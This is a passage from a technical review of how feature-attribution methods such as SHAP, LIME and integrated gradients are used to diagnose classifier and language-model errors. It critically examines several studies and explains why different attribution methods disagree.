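A program that always answered "non-toxic" would score 92% on this test. The trained model scored two percentage points higher but missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments (38%). Its 118 false positives are only 3% of the non-toxic comments, so its error rate is much higher on toxic comments. Dhara and Sheth nevertheless take the similar numbers of false positives and false negatives as a sign that the model favors neither label.

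To find out why the model made these mistakes, they applied SHAP and integrated gradients to individual comments. In false positives, which were not abusive in context, the attribution scores were concentrated on isolated trigger words, such as a swear word or a political term. One false positive was a sarcastic remark about "Lady" Hillary looking down on the "deplorable masses". The false negatives were mostly indirect or rhetorical insults, and their scores were weak and spread over many words.

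These patterns are plausible, but Dhara and Sheth selected the examples behind them, left out borderline predictions, and did not count how many of the 238 errors fit either pattern. SHAP also gave its highest scores to a few insulting words in comments that the model correctly labeled toxic, so high scores on a few words do not distinguish false alarms from correct detections.

The word scores in false negatives are weak partly because both methods' scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. If the model gives an insult about the same toxicity score as the baseline, the insult's word scores must add up to almost zero. Harmless comments that the model labelled correctly should show much the same pattern. It would be more informative to know whether the insulting phrase itself scored near zero, or scored highly but was offset by negative scores on other words.

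A study of spam filters has a similar weakness. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to label emails as spam or legitimate. The best, based on Google's Gemma 2, correctly labelled 91% of the emails in a mixed test set. One of its errors was to label a computer-security newsletter as legitimate when it was spam. According to SHAP, "Security" and "Industry News" counted towards "legitimate" and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". Bobe and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to treat a professional style as a sign of legitimacy.

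They based this conclusion on a few failures they inspected by hand, and they call the result a snapshot. The newsletter also may not be an error, since whether it is spam depends on whether the recipient asked for it.

Doubtful labels were common in this data. The model confidently disagreed with the label on 9,834 of 54,743 emails, or 18%. One email labelled legitimate was a classic advance-fee fraud that began by asking for the reader's "confidence in this transaction". Attributions had no role in finding these emails, and SHAP only showed afterwards which words had driven the model's predictions. The 18% is uncertain because it depends on the model's own predictions, and it is hard to reconcile with the test result, where the same model disagreed with only 9% of the labels.

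### Evidence in the wrong place

The expected location of the evidence is easier to identify in medical images. Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, trained three networks to detect lung cancer in CT scans: a small convolutional network; ResNet50, a larger network already trained on everyday photographs; and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and compares them with one another. They then used LIME, with 1,000 altered versions of each scan, to see which regions each network relied on.

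In every misclassified scan, most of the highlighted regions lay outside the lungs, in places such as the chest wall or the background. In correctly classified scans, they were mostly inside. If this pattern is reliable, hospital software could use it to flag predictions that rest on the wrong part of the body.

However, there were very few errors. Poudel and Veksler report accuracies instead of error counts, but the counts can be estimated from them:

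| Network | Accuracy | Errors if the test set had 144 images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 98.61% | 2 |
| Small convolutional network | 97.91% | 3 |
| Vision transformer | 93.75% | 9 |

A test set would need at least 144 images to produce all three accuracies, but the stated split sets aside a tenth of the 1,190 scans, or 119, for testing. With either number, the three networks made only about a dozen errors in total.

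Poudel and Veksler also do not report how many correct predictions had evidence outside the lungs. Three networks tested on 144 images would make 432 predictions, 418 of them correct. Suppose LIME highlighted regions outside the lungs for a fifth of the correct predictions, or 84. Such maps would then accompany 84 correct predictions and 14 wrong ones, so 86% of warnings based on them would be false alarms.

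The study also found that the networks' predicted probabilities correlated with one another at 0.99 or higher, while their LIME scores for the same regions correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. Poudel and Veksler argue that the networks reached the same answers from different parts of the image, which matters because people often take agreement between several models as extra confirmation of a diagnosis.

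Noise from LIME's random sampling could produce the same numbers. If two runs on the same network correlated at only 0.3, a correlation of 0.25 between different networks would mean very little. Noise might also explain some of the pattern in the errors, because the lungs fill only part of a CT image and scores scattered at random would often fall mostly outside them.

#### Formatting debris in hospital records

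Text classifiers can also appear to rely on parts of the input that should not matter. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) used 467 discharge summaries for patients with kidney stones. They trained a language model to predict whether a patient had stayed in hospital longer than the median, and applied LIME to 20 of the summaries. The tokens most often in LIME's top ten included underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your". Medical terms such as "ureteral" and "cystoscopy" stood out only after the researchers filtered out the others.

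The underscores could be a cue the model really uses rather than a fault of LIME. In these records, underscores replace names, dates and other identifying details. Longer or more eventful stays give more to write about, so their summaries may contain more underscores. The model would then be using an artefact of the privacy software.

A second experiment suggests that much of the debris hardly affects the predictions. When Miok and colleagues deleted the top ten tokens one at a time, the model's confidence dropped sharply after the first one or two deletions and changed little after the third or fourth. Their count of common tokens, however, weights all ten equally, so the debris may come mostly from the bottom of the lists.

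The study doesn't show whether any of these tokens causes errors. The researchers did not select the 20 summaries as examples of model errors, and they do not report the model's accuracy.

### Linking a feature to the error rate

Counting can show whether a suspicious feature is associated with errors. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, did this for a program that judges whether a person or a language model wrote a text. The program used 30 measurements, such as the range of vocabulary and the number of paragraphs. On 10,000 test texts, its F1 score was about 0.8. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that were AI-written with the share of AI-written texts that the program flagged. Always answering "AI" would give an F1 score of 0.77. The program wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts, or 74%.

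SHAP ranked the number of paragraphs as the most influential measurement, followed by the compression ratio, which is the size of the text file after compression divided by its original size. The researchers then compared these measurements across the four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Texts | Median paragraphs | Mean compression ratio | Median compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI text, flagged | 6,141 | 1 | 0.535 | 0.510 |
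| Human text, flagged | 2,753 | 1 | 0.574 | 0.548 |
| Human text, cleared | 967 | 17 | 0.628 | 0.518 |
| AI text, missed | 139 | 3 | 0.724 | 0.557 |

The human texts that the program flagged usually had one paragraph, while those it cleared had a median of 17. The program seems to have learned to treat text without line breaks as machine-written. An easy intervention test would be to remove the line breaks from the cleared texts, keep every word, and count how many the program then flags.

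The evidence about compression is weaker. Pudasaini and colleagues argue that the program associates a low ratio, a sign of repetitive text, with AI. The means support this, but the medians for flagged AI texts and cleared human texts are almost the same, so a minority of texts with extreme ratios must produce the difference in means. These are probably very short texts, which compress badly whoever wrote them. The most common length among the missed AI texts was 14 words. Text length may therefore explain much of what looks like an effect of writing style.

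#### Barlow

Photographs don't come with a table of measurements. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, built a system called Barlow to create one. They applied it to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The procedure for each class is:

1. Run its photographs through a second network and record the network's internal features. This network has been through adversarial training, which makes it resist small, deliberate changes to an image. People find the features of such networks easier to recognise.
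2. Mark each photograph as right or wrong for the model under study, and keep the 20 features that carry the most information about which ones are wrong.
3. Fit a small decision tree that uses these features to divide the photographs into groups with high and low error rates.
4. Show the engineer what the deciding feature responds to, using example photographs, heat maps and versions of the photographs altered to strengthen the feature.

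Two numbers describe each group $C$:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{errors in } C}{\text{photographs in } C}, \qquad \text{error coverage} = \frac{\text{errors in } C}{\text{all errors}}$$

For photographs of purses, the model's overall error rate was 30.9%. The tree split them on a feature that seemed to respond to buckles. Where the feature was weak, the error rate was 41.8%, and this group contained 64.1% of all the errors. It follows that the group's share of the photographs was

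$$\frac{0.641 \times 0.309}{0.418} \approx 0.47$$

The other 53% of photographs had an error rate of 21%, so the model was about twice as likely to miss a purse when no buckle was visible. When the model labelled a photograph "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, it was wrong about 16% of the time if a feature resembling a dog collar was strong, and 32% if that feature was weak.

Such groups were common. For a standard network, a single split found a group in 60% of the classes with an error rate at least ten percentage points above the class average and more than a fifth of the errors. Singla and colleagues also showed the system to 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft. All 14 could describe the deciding feature in at least one of the two cases they examined, and ten could in both. One said that a feature for seat belts looked like a hair detector.

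The main weakness is that the features come from a different network from the one that made the errors, so the standard network might not respond to buckles at all. Purses without a visible buckle may be harder to recognise for other reasons, perhaps because they are softer in shape or photographed from further away. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational.

#### Later versions for text

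*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same idea to text. It describes a tool based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. The user picks a kind of error, such as a science story that the model labelled "business", and the tool ranks the features by how often the model makes that error on the texts that activate them.

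*UNMASK* (2026) adds a statistical test. If a cue $b$ is associated with label $k$, the texts to examine are those that contain the cue but belong to another class. The test compares

$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat{y} = k \mid b \text{ present},\ y \neq k)$$

with the corresponding rate when the cue is absent, where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $y$ the true label. In the earlier example of cars and boats, the model mislabelled 90% of the boats on trailers beside a road but only 15 of the other 450 boats, or 3%. Chance could hardly produce a difference that large. The screening step in *UNMASK* discards cues that fail this test, and only those that pass go on to an experiment with altered texts.

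### Changing the feature

The clearest link between a feature and an error comes from changing the feature. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made this easy by simplifying the last layer of a network. That layer computes the raw score of class $c$ as a weighted sum of internal features $h_j$:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{cj} h_j$$

A standard ImageNet network uses 2,048 features for every class. Wong and colleagues refitted the weights with a penalty that set most of them to zero and left 20 to 30 features per class. This reduced accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%.

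A sum of so few terms is easy to take apart. Setting feature $k$ to zero reduces the wrong class's lead over the true class by exactly

$$(w_{\text{wrong},k} - w_{\text{true},k})\, h_k$$

Wong and colleagues applied contrastive attribution to internal features instead of pixels. They found that for more than 30% of the misclassified images, setting one feature to zero corrected the model's answer.

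This shows that many errors depend on a single feature, but it is not a way to repair the model. Choosing which feature to switch off requires knowing the right answer, and the same feature may support correct answers in other photographs. An error is also easier to reverse when the wrong class is only slightly ahead.

To find out what in the photograph had activated the feature, Wong and colleagues showed annotators each misclassified image along with pictures representing the top feature of the predicted class and the top feature of the true class. They did not name either class. Annotators said the predicted class's feature was present in 71% of the images, compared with 17% for a random feature. They judged the predicted class's feature a better match than the true class's in 60% of the images. So in most cases the network had responded to something that people could see too. For one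 error involving maracas, the researchers suggest adding training photographs of maracas without red tips.

A more recent method is designed to describe the cue in words automatically. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) tests it on 100 misclassified images for each of several models. In one image, a model had labelled a jay as a little blue heron. Existing methods produced phrases such as "bird in motion", which would suit almost any photograph of a bird. The new method produced "wetland habitat", and most of the training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands. The background is therefore a likely cause of the error, but pasting the jay onto a different background would be a better test.

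#### A repair that reversed the bias

Wong and colleagues compared two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. Earlier researchers had found that the original treated the names of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as evidence of toxicity, and had trained a new version to remove this bias. Wong and colleagues gave both versions a sparse last layer and used LIME to list the words that activated each remaining feature. In the original, identity words made up 27% of the words listed for features that indicated toxicity. In the new version, identity words no longer counted as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words listed for features that indicated a comment was not toxic.

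To test this, the researchers added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the repaired classifier had labelled correctly. The label changed to "non-toxic" in 74% of cases. It changed in 62% with the classifier's ordinary last layer, so the sparse layer had not created the problem.

The size of the effect is less certain. In the three published examples, the toxicity score started at 0.51 or 0.52, just above the threshold of 0.5, and fell by 0.03 to 0.06. If most of the sentences were this close to the threshold, a small drop would have been enough to change the label. Adding a neutral word to the same sentences would show how much of the effect was specific to "christianity".

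### Wrong answers from generative models

Researchers have only recently begun to apply input attribution to the errors of generative models. Tan and colleagues studied small language models and found that neglect of relevant words was the most common pattern. They also tested the attributions on 60 failures by masking the highest-scoring input tokens one at a time until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with their version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which worked every time, and 3.7 with plain gradients, which failed in two cases.

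The high-scoring tokens therefore helped produce the errors. But the test only required the model to abandon its wrong token, and the replacement could have been wrong too. Masking can also make a prompt harder to understand.

One task was to write a function that lists the even digits between two numbers, $a$ and $b$, regardless of which is larger. The correct program starts counting from the smaller number, but the one written by a model with 0.6 billion parameters started from $a$. An earlier occurrence of "(a" in the prompt had a high attribution score, as if the model had copied it. The same text contributed much less in a model with 8 billion parameters.

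In another case, scores for the input were not enough to explain the error. The prompt told the model to repeat a request word for word and then suggest two product names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model should have opened the brackets, but it wrote "First", apparently continuing to copy the prompt. The tokens for the brackets counted strongly against this error, so the model had not ignored them. Tan and colleagues could see how the error arose only by tracing the scores through the layers. Support for the brackets and for "First" grew at a similar rate in the early layers, but support for "First" became stronger in the later ones.

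Tan and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which most current systems use, in three of their four tests. When they turned it back on for 21 instruction-following failures, their description of the error stayed the same in 16 of them.

#### Errors that begin in the model's own text

Attributions on a language model's long answers can be misread in a way that a classifier's can't, because the model's input includes its own output. When it writes its two-hundredth token, its input consists of the prompt and the 199 tokens it has already written. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) calls it the self-attribution fallacy to read scores for this whole input as if they described the prompt alone.

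Suppose a model summarises a report and invents a date. If the highest scores fall on the model's own previous sentence, they show how the summary led to the date but not which part of the report, if any, contributed to the error. Restricting the scores to the prompt shows only which words in the report favoured the date, given what the model had already written. Neither result explains why the model wrote the previous sentence, where the error may have begun, so that sentence needs a separate attribution.

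#### Seeing objects that are not there

Models that accept images sometimes report objects that are absent or overlook ones that are present. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, studied such errors on yes-or-no questions about whether a photograph contains a given object. Their method, EAGLE, divides the photograph into regions and searches for the set $S$ that gives the highest value of

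$$p(y \mid S) + \big[1 - p(y \mid V \setminus S)\big]$$

where $V$ is the set of all regions and $y$ is the answer being explained. The first term is high if the regions in $S$ are enough to produce the answer on their own, and the second is high if the model can't produce it without them. For an error, Chen and colleagues explain the correct answer, which also shows which regions worked against it.

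The researchers then removed the regions responsible for the error until the model answered correctly. In one photograph, LLaVA-1.5, an open model, reported a snowboard that wasn't there, and EAGLE traced the mistake to a surfboard. In another, the model InternVL3.5 failed to detect a spoon partly hidden by a fork, but recognised it when the researchers removed the head of the fork. Removing at most 10% of the regions corrected slightly more than twice as many errors with EAGLE as with the best competing method on all three models they compared.

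The comparison favours EAGLE somewhat, because its search already selects regions by how the answer changes without them. A yes-or-no question also has only one alternative to a wrong answer, so any change that flips the model's answer corrects it. It would help to know how often removing the same amount of the image at random does this. The search is also slow. Ranking 64 regions takes 2,080 runs of the model, and a single explanation took several minutes in most of the experiments.

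Both studies used models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to the leading systems, which are far more capable and probably make fewer simple mistakes like overlooking the word "commas".

### What counting errors would have shown anyway

Many of the most worrying figures in these studies don't depend on attribution. A confusion matrix is enough to calculate that the toxicity classifier missed 38% of toxic comments, or that the AI-text detector flagged 74% of human texts. The doubtful labels in the email data came from comparing predictions with labels. Even Barlow's finding about purses is a difference between the error rates of two subgroups, and the engineer uses the heat maps mainly to see what the members of each subgroup have in common.

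Attribution usually helped by suggesting what to count. Such a suggestion adds little when there are few candidates. An analyst could have compared all 30 of the AI-text detector's measurements between right and wrong answers in a few minutes, and would have noticed the difference in paragraphs. It is much more useful for a text classifier, which can respond to any of tens of thousands of words, or for photographs, which have no list of features to go through.

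The repaired toxicity classifier is the best example. Researchers needed people to label which comments mentioned which groups before they could measure the original bias by counting. Wong and colleagues found the reversed bias from lists of words, without those labels, and then confirmed it by editing sentences.

Attribution can also help when two cues always occur together, like the asphalt and the trailers in the photographs of boats. The test in *UNMASK* would pass both cues, but a heat map can at least suggest which one the model used. Similarly, the lung scans all contain both lungs and chest wall, so no subgroup count could separate their effects.

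Error rates are more useful than attributions when a model fails because something is missing from the input. If a model fails to recognise a purse because it has no buckle, a heat map can only highlight what is in the photograph, such as the strap or the table underneath, and may lead the engineer to investigate the wrong cue. Barlow found the pattern because it compared purses with and without a buckle. Engineers who examine only the attributions for failed cases would probably miss it.

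## How much do attribution methods agree, and why do they differ?

Two attribution methods will often give different explanations of the same error. For example, LIME might give the highest score to the asphalt beside the boat, while integrated gradients gives it to the trailer's wheels. Before choosing between them, an engineer needs to know how much the explanations differ and whether the difference comes from the model or from the methods' settings.

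### Measuring agreement

Most comparisons use only the top $k$ features, since analysts rarely read further down the list. The ranking goes by the size of the scores and ignores their signs. Suppose method A's top five words for a misclassified text are a, b, c, d and e, in that order, and method B's are a, c, f, b and g. Suppose also that c favours the wrong label according to A and counts against it according to B, while a and b have the same sign in both. With $k = 5$, the usual measures give:

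| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both lists, divided by $k$ | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Rank agreement | Features in the same position in both lists, divided by $k$ | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Sign agreement | Features in both lists with the same sign, divided by $k$ | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features with the same position and sign, divided by $k$ | 1/5 = 0.2 |
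| Jaccard index | Features in both lists, divided by features in either list | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |

If c had the same sign in both lists, sign agreement would rise to 0.6.

When two lists of length $k$ share $m$ features, feature agreement is $m/k$ and the Jaccard index is $m/(2k - m)$. Each can be computed from the other, but the Jaccard index is lower for any partial overlap. A paper that reports a Jaccard index of 0.43 may therefore have found the same amount of agreement as one that reports a feature agreement of 0.6.

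Rank agreement is very strict. If method B had listed b, c, d, e and a, it would have picked exactly the same words as method A, but rank agreement would be zero because every word has moved. A softer version, weighted rank agreement, gives partial credit for near misses:

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{f \in T_A \cap T_B} \left(1 - \frac{|R_A(f) - R_B(f)|}{k}\right)$$

where $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the two lists and $R_A(f)$ and $R_B(f)$ are the positions of feature $f$. In the original example, a keeps its position, b moves by two places and c by one, so the result is $(1 + 0.6 + 0.8)/5 = 0.48$.

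Two more measures compare the order of any set of $n$ features that the analyst chooses. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks (the formula assumes no ties). It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order. For the words a, b and c, the methods disagree only about whether b comes before c, so rank correlation is 0.5 and pairwise rank agreement is 2/3.

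### A comparison of six methods

The best-known study is *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* by Krishna and colleagues (2024, first released in 2022). They began by interviewing 25 data scientists about what counts as a disagreement between two explanations. The interviewees mentioned differences in the top features, their order, their signs, and the relative order of particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit score. Of the 25, 84% said they regularly ran into such disagreements. The researchers based the measures above, except the Jaccard index, on these answers.

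The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradients, input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added. They used four kinds of data:

| Data | Output | Models | Inputs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (7 features) | A criminal defendant's risk score, high or low | Logistic regression, random forest, boosted trees, neural network | 1,198 |
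| German Credit (20 features) | Credit risk | The same four types | 200 |
| AG News | Topic of a news item | LSTM, a network that reads text in order | 7,600 |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs | One of 1,000 object classes | ResNet-18 | 1,449 |

They called a disagreement non-trivial if fewer than 75% of the features matched, or if rank correlation was below 0.5.

On the COMPAS neural network, agreement depended heavily on the pair of methods. Gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and input-times-gradient with integrated gradients, but the first two methods agreed much less with the last two. Of the 15 pairs, 14 had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Feature agreement was higher than rank agreement, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features, so any two lists had to share at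 least three.

Disagreement was worse for text. The researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average news item. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so their lists had, on average, at most about one word in the same position. The lists had more words in common than this suggests, at least for similar methods. Gradients and input-times-gradient, for example, shared 61% of their top words. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, and Kernel SHAP's was 0.113.

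The photographs gave both the highest and the lowest agreement. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions of each picture, had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement may depend on how finely a method divides the picture. This is likely, but the experiment can't isolate the effect because it used different methods to score regions and pixels. The regions also came from outlines of whole objects, so most photographs probably had only a few regions to rank.

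#### Does a more complex model cause more disagreement?

On both tabular datasets, the methods disagreed at least as much about the neural network as about logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate with a simple explanation, so different methods are more likely to go wrong in different ways.

The evidence for this is thin. The four gradient-based methods don't work on tree models, so only LIME and Kernel SHAP could be compared there, and they disagreed to a similar degree on both types of tree model. Agreement between the methods also did not change drastically with the number of features, which ranged from 7 to 128 across four tabular datasets, although LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed less with the other methods on the largest dataset.

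Complexity also can't explain why methods disagree about logistic regression, whose raw score is a simple weighted sum of the features.

#### How practitioners chose

In a second study, 25 people with at least a year's experience in data science each saw five pairs of conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions. Twelve of them had also taken part in the interviews. They judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. When asked which explanation they would rely on, they answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts it appeared in, and input-times-gradient in 7.0%.

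Participants' reasons had little to do with the particular model being explained. A third of the reasons cited a method's theory or how recently it was published, and 23% cited the idea that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Another 32% favoured the explanation that better matched intuition. Participants had been told to assume that the prediction was correct, which makes intuition a more reasonable guide than it would be for an error, where the true explanation may well look odd.

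Of 19 participants who used explanation methods and answered a question about their everyday work, 14 had noticed disagreements. Seven resolved the disagreements with personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

### Different quantities

A linear model shows how methods can disagree when nobody is in doubt about what the model computes. Suppose a hospital predicts the length of a patient's stay in days as

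$$F(x) = 3x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.5x_3$$

where $x_1$ is 1 for an emergency admission and 0 otherwise, $x_2$ is age in years, and $x_3$ is the number of earlier admissions. The patient is a 60-year-old emergency case with eight earlier admissions, and the model predicts 13 days. In the training data, 90% of patients are emergencies, the average age is 62, and the average number of earlier admissions is two. The model's average prediction is 9.9 days.

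| Feature | Gradient | Input-times-gradient | SHAP, with the training data as background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | **3** | 3 | 0.3 |
| Age | 0.1 | **6** | −0.2 |
| Earlier admissions | 0.5 | 4 | **3** |

The three methods rank three different features first, and all three calculations are exact. The gradient is the number of days the model would add for one more unit of each feature. Input-times-gradient divides the 13 predicted days among the features, while SHAP divides the 3.1 days by which this prediction exceeds the average. Age scores +6 under input-times-gradient because it contributes six days to the total, and −0.2 under SHAP because the patient is slightly younger than average.

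If the patient went home after nine days and the analyst wants to know why the prediction was unusually high, the SHAP column is the most relevant. The gradient column also depends on each feature's units. Measuring age in decades would raise its gradient from 0.1 to 1 without changing any prediction or the other two columns.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that most disagreement arises in this way. They sort methods for neural networks into four groups:

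| Group | Examples | Comparison point |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Gradients, SmoothGrad | None; the scores measure sensitivity to small changes |
| Fixed-reference | Input-times-gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation | Implicit, usually zero |
| Reference-based | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | One baseline, chosen by the analyst |
| Shapley-based | DeepSHAP, expected gradients | Many baselines drawn from the data |

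To test how much the groups differ, the researchers generated artificial data in which the outcome was a sum of separate effects, so they knew each feature's true contribution. They trained 200 neural networks for each setting and checked, for each feature, whether its scores rose and fell with its true contributions across 1,000 test cases. Shapley-based methods and reference-based methods using the average as baseline tracked the true contributions closely, but gradients did not.

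Two methods can agree closely on how a feature's score varies across cases and still rank the features differently within one case. In the hospital example, input-times-gradient gives earlier admissions exactly one day more than SHAP does for every patient, so the two methods' scores for that feature are perfectly correlated. But the gap is 2.7 days for an emergency admission and 6.2 for age, which is enough to reorder the features for any one patient. Koenen and Wright found the same pattern in the COMPAS data. Methods often disagreed about a defendant's top two features, but their scores for each feature were highly correlated across defendants when plain gradients were left out.

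In error analysis, the feature that ranks highest for a single error depends on the baseline. But when comparing how earlier admissions scored in the errors and in the correct predictions, input-times-gradient and SHAP give the same difference, because the extra day cancels out.

Data preparation can also create or remove disagreement. Engineers often standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Zero then represents the average patient, so input-times-gradient and SHAP give identical scores in the linear example. In Koenen and Wright's simulations, methods with a zero baseline were less accurate on uncentred data, especially when the effects were non-linear. Using the average as the baseline corrected this for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

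A method can also be poor at one task and good at another. Koenen and Wright made only 10 of 20 features relevant and checked which features each method ranked in its top ten. For linear effects, gradients separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones almost perfectly. Integrated gradients with an average baseline did worse. With that baseline, an important feature can drop out of the top ten when its value is close to average.

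Koenen and Wright conclude that the disagreement problem comes mainly from different baselines. But their simulations had no correlated or interacting features, and real errors often involve both. When features interact, the difference between two methods' scores may not be constant, and using the same baseline may not make them agree. In the earlier review containing "not" and "good", for example, occlusion gives each word 1 and SHAP gives each word 1/2, although both use a review with neither word as the baseline.

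#### Two kinds of Shapley value

Even two SHAP programs can disagree when features are correlated. The Shapley formula requires the model's expected output when only some of the features are known, and Sarpong and Commey describe two common ways to calculate it. The interventional version fills in the unknown features with values from the background data, regardless of the known features' values. The conditional version uses only values that occur together with the known ones.

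Suppose a model's score for "car" is 1 if a photograph contains a road and 0 otherwise, and it ignores trailers completely. In the background data, half of the photographs contain both a road and a trailer, and the other half contain neither. The average score is 0.5, so for a photograph with both there is 0.5 to divide:

| Version | Road | Trailer |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

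The conditional version gives the trailer half of the credit because knowing that there is a trailer is enough to know that there is a road. This misleads an engineer who wants to know what the model responds to. The interventional version avoids this problem, but it has to run the model on trailers without roads, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a "Shapley value" is not fully defined until the analyst states which version it is.

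### One method with different settings

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, found that even occlusion, a simple method, gave results that depended heavily on the size of the patch and on what replaced the covered pixels.

They trained a network to mark flooded areas in satellite radar images, using about 450 images from eleven floods. To explain a prediction, they replaced one patch of the image at a time and measured how much the probability of water fell in the rest of the area the network had marked as water. They tried patches of 8 × 8, 32 × 32 and 128 × 128 pixels, both as squares and as irregular regions that followed the outlines in the image.

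Larger patches received larger scores simply because they removed more of the picture. A large square over a narrow river also covers the banks, so its score can't show whether the river or the land was responsible. Irregular regions that followed the river reduced this problem.

The replacement mattered even more. The researchers tried five:

- the lowest value in the image;
- the average value of the background;
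- a random value based on the surrounding pixels;
- a patch from another image;
- the original pixels in shuffled order.

With the lowest value, almost everything received a positive score, and land usually scored higher than water. This is probably because water looks dark in radar images, so a very dark patch on land acts more like false water than missing information, which confuses the model. With the background average, the signs varied from scene to scene. Water supported the prediction in some groups of images but appeared to count against it in others. Shuffling the pixels mostly highlighted the shoreline, where it mixed land and water.

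To see which maps were faithful, Schlegel and Hänsch deleted regions in order of their scores and checked how well the model still found the water. They divided the images into five groups based on the amount and shape of the water and on the scores themselves. With maps made using the lowest value, performance fell slowly until the deletions reached the water, then dropped sharply. In some groups with little water, this drop came only after they had removed 85% to 95% of the regions, which means the maps had ranked the decisive evidence near the bottom. With maps made using the background average, performance collapsed early in the two groups where water had scored positively, but late in the other three.

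Filling the removed region with random values or with patches from other images gave much the same maps as filling it with the background average. Most of the data is background, so all three replacements usually filled the region with background. In three of the five groups, these maps agreed with one another but ranked land above the water that the model depended on.

The deletion test had a similar problem. The researchers first deleted regions by adding random noise, but the model labelled the noisy areas as water whatever had been there before, so they instead replaced water with average background and background with average water. A different replacement might have changed which maps looked faithful.

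### Words and phrases

In text, some disagreement comes from scoring units that are too small. Suppose a model wrongly labels "The film is not worth your time" as a positive review. Two methods explain its score for "negative", which was too low to win:

| Method | "not" | "worth" | "your" | "time" | Whole phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

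The two methods rank different words highest but highlight exactly the same phrase, so an analyst can use either one to check whether the criticism influenced the model's prediction.

In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) found that different attribution methods tend to select different classes of words, so they systematically pick different members of the same phrase. Much of the disagreement disappeared when the researchers compared phrases instead of individual tokens. Agreement also improved when they let the number of important phrases vary instead of using the same number $k$ for every text.

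Interactions between words are another reason to expect this. If the program treats "not good" as a single feature, occlusion and SHAP have no joint effect to divide between the two words, and both give the phrase a score of 1.

Some of the improvement in agreement from using larger units is due to chance, though, since two methods are more likely to match by luck when there are fewer units to choose from. Phrase scores can also hide the cause of an error. If the model gives too much weight to "worth" and too little to "not", the analyst needs the scores for the individual words to see this.

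### Sampling noise

LIME, Kernel SHAP and SmoothGrad all use random samples, so some of their disagreement with other methods may be noise, as it may have been in the lung scans. Krishna and colleagues reduced this noise by increasing the number of samples until the scores settled, which took 2,000 samples for the tabular data, so most of the disagreement they measured is probably not noise. Noise could account for much of the disagreement in a quick comparison that uses a program's default settings.

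### Checking whether a disagreement is real

Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements to five choices: how a method represents missing features, its baseline, the path it follows from the baseline to the input, the altered inputs it tries, and the rule it uses to pass scores back through a network. They propose a short procedure for investigating a conflict:

1. Check that both methods explain the same target output and score the same units.
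2. Compare their baselines and the way they treat missing features.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with many more samples or steps.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the methods still conflict after these checks.

Step 1 is especially important for errors, because one program may explain the predicted class's score while another explains the difference between that score and the true class's. The analyst should also check whether either program has taken absolute values, which would hide any disagreement about signs.

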